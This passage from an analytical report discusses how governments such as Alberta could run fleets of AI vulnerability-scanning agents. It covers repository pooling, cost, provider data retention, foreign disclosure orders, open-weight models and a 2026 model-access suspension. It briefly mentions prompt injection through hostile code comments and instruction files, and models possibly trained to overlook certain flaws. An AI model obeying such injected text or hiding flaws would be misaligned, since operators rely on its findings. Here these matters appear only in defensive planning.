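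Separate fleets also lose some coverage. If Alberta's ministries are equal in size, only about 4% of its 5.8 million pairs of repositories are within a single ministry. This overstates the loss, because programs in the same ministry are more likely to be connected. But shared login and payment services connect many departments, and the British teams found that models could trace flaws across service boundaries.

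Alford says Alberta's ministries have acted independently over time, creating a sprawl of technology that he compares to a medieval city. That supports having a central team that can see how the systems connect. His ministry already maintains the systems of all 27 ministries, so even separate fleets there might have the same staff.

A reasonable compromise is for one team to maintain a single harness and run it separately for each pool of repositories, so that the same software isn't built 27 times. An infected update to the harness or an intruder who took over an administrator's account could still reach every pool. The team should therefore update one pool before the others and give no single administrator access to all of them.

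Model tokens are a minor part of the cost of separate fleets, at least for small projects. The nine British organisations spent an average of about £1,400 each on tokens. Letting each team build its own tools helped GC3 compare designs, but the staff time needed to maintain nine harnesses permanently would cost far more than the tokens.

#### Using rules to limit what the model reads

A rules engine can reduce cost and the amount of code that leaves the organisation. If it flags one line in every 1,000 and the model reads 100 lines around each flag, the model reads at most 10% of the code. For Alberta, that would be about 470 million tokens instead of 4.7 billion.

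It also means that hostile comments can't steer the only component that reads every file. The engine still needs isolation in case an update is infected, as Trivy's was, and one of the British teams used Trivy. Another drawback is that the model may never see a flaw that matches no rule, such as a missing permission check.

#### Expanding in stages

An organisation can use these arrangements one after another:

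1. Scan public code, which attackers can already read.
2. Run the rules engine over all private code and let models review what it flags.
3. Let models read private repositories more fully, one pool at a time, starting with systems that outsiders can reach.

Before each expansion, the operator should check that the fleet finds planted flaws, that the stop procedure works, and that teams are keeping up with repairs. The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's scope. Starting the third stage with exposed systems means that a tax portal is reviewed before hundreds of harmless internal tools.

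Retiring old programs also leaves less code to scan. Anthropic reports that one Alberta ministry has 185 legacy applications, which the province plans to consolidate into 16.

### What the model provider sees and keeps

The model provider receives all the code a worker reads, the worker's instructions and the findings it writes. If one provider serves the whole fleet, its records could reveal much of what is in the findings store, even if the organisation keeps the store itself secure.

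How long the provider keeps this data depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic says some misuse is visible only across many requests, so automated systems check the stored data for it. The company may keep data longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it. A fleet constantly asks for vulnerabilities and exploits, so its traffic may be more likely than most to trigger an investigation.

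The rule still applies to customers who buy the model through another company's cloud. AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer agrees to share data with the provider. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the rule also overrode existing zero-retention agreements, in which a provider promises not to store a customer's data.

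Under a 30-day retention rule, the provider holds the data from a one-day sweep for about a month. If a fleet rereads the same code every month, the provider always has a recent copy of whatever the model read.

Anthropic softened the rule in September after customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a new system that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Despite the article's title, 30-day retention was still the default in late November. The temporary exemption covered Fable but not Mythos, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

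Zero retention in this arrangement covers only the storage and later review of data. The provider's servers still process readable code, and Anthropic's real-time safety checks still apply. The contract also wouldn't require anyone to delete copies in the operator's transcripts or in another company's gateway logs.

Alberta's scan used Opus and Sonnet, which are not covered models. Data retention for these models depends on the customer's agreement and settings, so an operator should check both before sending private code.

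#### Orders to disclose data

A court or government may order a provider to hand over data it holds, including code. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls even if it is stored abroad, such as in a data centre in Canada or Britain.

D-Central, a Canadian technology company, rates Anthropic's direct service as highly exposed to this law and reports that the service had no Canadian region in June 2026. The rating is not a legal opinion and doesn't show how likely an order is.

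Zero retention helps because a provider can't disclose text it no longer has. A court might still order the provider to preserve future traffic, and the customer might not be told. A public body and its lawyers should establish who can read its data, in which countries, and whether the provider must notify it of such an order.

### Commercial, government and self-hosted models

An operator can send code to a commercial service, use a government cloud, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

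| Option | Who receives the code | Who can cut off access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | The provider, and sometimes a cloud company | The provider or its government | The operator relies on the provider's contract and security |
| Government cloud | The cloud company, in a separate environment | The cloud company or the government that controls access | Other governments may not be able to use it |
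| Open-weight model on the owner's machines | Only the organisation | Nobody outside can switch off an installed copy | The organisation needs hardware, staff and its own tests |

#### MDASH in Azure Government

Azure Government is a separate version of Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies. MeriTalk reports that in September 2026 Microsoft released a preview of its MDASH scanner there for selected US government customers and authorised partners. According to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Brings 100+ Agent AI Security Scanner to Azure Government Partners*, MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents to find, validate and prioritise vulnerabilities.

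Microsoft (2026) says MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the flaws Microsoft had confirmed in one Windows component over five years, and 100% in another. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, it scored 88.45%, about five points ahead of the next system. These are the company's own figures, and the models may have seen descriptions of some of the older flaws during training.

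A government cloud can keep code inside an environment that an agency has already approved for sensitive work. US agencies should still ask which models MDASH uses and what data the models' developers keep, because Anthropic's retention rule also applies on Foundry, Microsoft's commercial model platform. The preview doesn't help a Canadian or British government.

#### Open-weight models

An operator that runs the model on its own machines removes the outside provider from the system. It can also keep the same model version for as long as it likes, which makes changes in the fleet's detection rate easier to explain.

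It is less clear how many flaws an open-weight model would miss. In Anthropic's June test, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduced the exploit. GC3 also concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models are similarly good at scanning code if the system around them is well designed. In both cases, the models may have performed similarly because the flaws were fairly easy to find.

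Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Cloudflare saw an early version of Mythos complete exploits that other models left unfinished. The gap between Mythos and other models is therefore probably small for common flaws and larger for difficult ones, but these comparisons don't measure it.

An operator can measure the gap on its own code by giving both models snapshots with the same planted flaws. The test needs to be fairly large, because if a commercial model finds 30 of 40 flaws and an open-weight model finds 24, the difference could easily be chance.

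Resistance to prompt injection needs testing too. The GitInject results cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they don't show how Kimi would respond to a hostile instruction file. An operator also can't easily tell whether a developer has trained a model to overlook certain flaws. A sandbox would stop such a model from leaking code but wouldn't make it report those flaws.

Computing power may be the main practical limit. Reading Alberta's 4.7 billion tokens in 20 hours requires about 65,000 tokens a second. Spreading the work over 30 days reduces this to 1,800, and using a rules engine to filter out 90% of the code reduces it further to 180. The agents would also need capacity to write and to reread files.

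Compute is now Alberta's tightest constraint, according to *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government* (Cioran, 2026). The guide cites the technology stack paper from the Velocity Papers, 21 technical papers that the Government of Alberta released on its methods. The province expects to exceed its token agreements and can't obtain infrastructure fast enough. Moving a large fleet onto its own machines would ease the pressure on those agreements but worsen the infrastructure shortage.

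The province is nevertheless interested in controlling more of its own technology. The OECD reports that Alberta is introducing language models on its own premises for questions about legislation and internal documents. A procurement notice on CanadaBuys, the federal tender site, describes a planned Alberta computing environment that must use "domestically controlled" software, AI models and platforms. It's unclear whether a Chinese model on Alberta's own servers would qualify, because "controlled" could refer to who developed the model or who runs it.

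Canada's federal government has similar aims. According to its *GC AI Platform*, the new platform is meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology and keep sensitive data under Canadian control. The platform begins with a wider release of CANChat, a chat assistant, which is a much less demanding use than an agent fleet.

### The June 2026 access restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the US.

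Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of the company's statement.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

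A Canadian or British fleet that used Opus and Sonnet, as Alberta's did, could have continued, but one built around Fable or Mythos would have stopped unless it had a replacement model ready. A 19-day delay might not matter much for a planned review, but it could be serious after a break-in, when defenders are trying to find flaws before the intruders use them.

Another restriction could last longer or cover more models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the lack of a set US process for approving frontier models as the main lesson. Anthropic has called for a durable and transparent one. Some US organisations regained access first, so a foreign government can't assume it would be among the first next time.

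A model can also be less useful when it returns after a restriction. To end the restriction, Anthropic added a safety classifier to Fable 5 that blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and the system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers also deliberately block some vulnerability searches, because attackers make the same requests. A fleet set to use Fable 5 may therefore do much of its work on Opus 4.8, so the operator should test the fleet's detection rate with that mixture of models.

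#### Keeping a replacement ready

Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage in finding vulnerabilities comes from the system around the models rather than from any single model. Microsoft sells such a system, but GC3 reached a similar conclusion from its hackathons. If they are right, an operator can change models without losing most of its investment, as long as its prompts, tools and output checks don't depend on one provider.

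The operator should run a small share of ordinary tasks, perhaps 5%, on the backup model to reveal problems such as incompatible tool calls before an emergency. A second American provider would protect against one company's outage but not against a US restriction on a whole class of models. Cioran also mentions disruption to model access as a shock that governments can't forecast, and advises them to keep their options open.

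A Canadian or British government could run an open-weight model on its own machines to review its most sensitive pool of repositories, and use a commercial model with a zero-retention agreement for the rest. The open-weight model might miss some difficult flaws, so a person could approve sending selected files to a stronger commercial model. If the commercial service became unavailable, the government's own machines could take over the most urgent scans, though probably more slowly.
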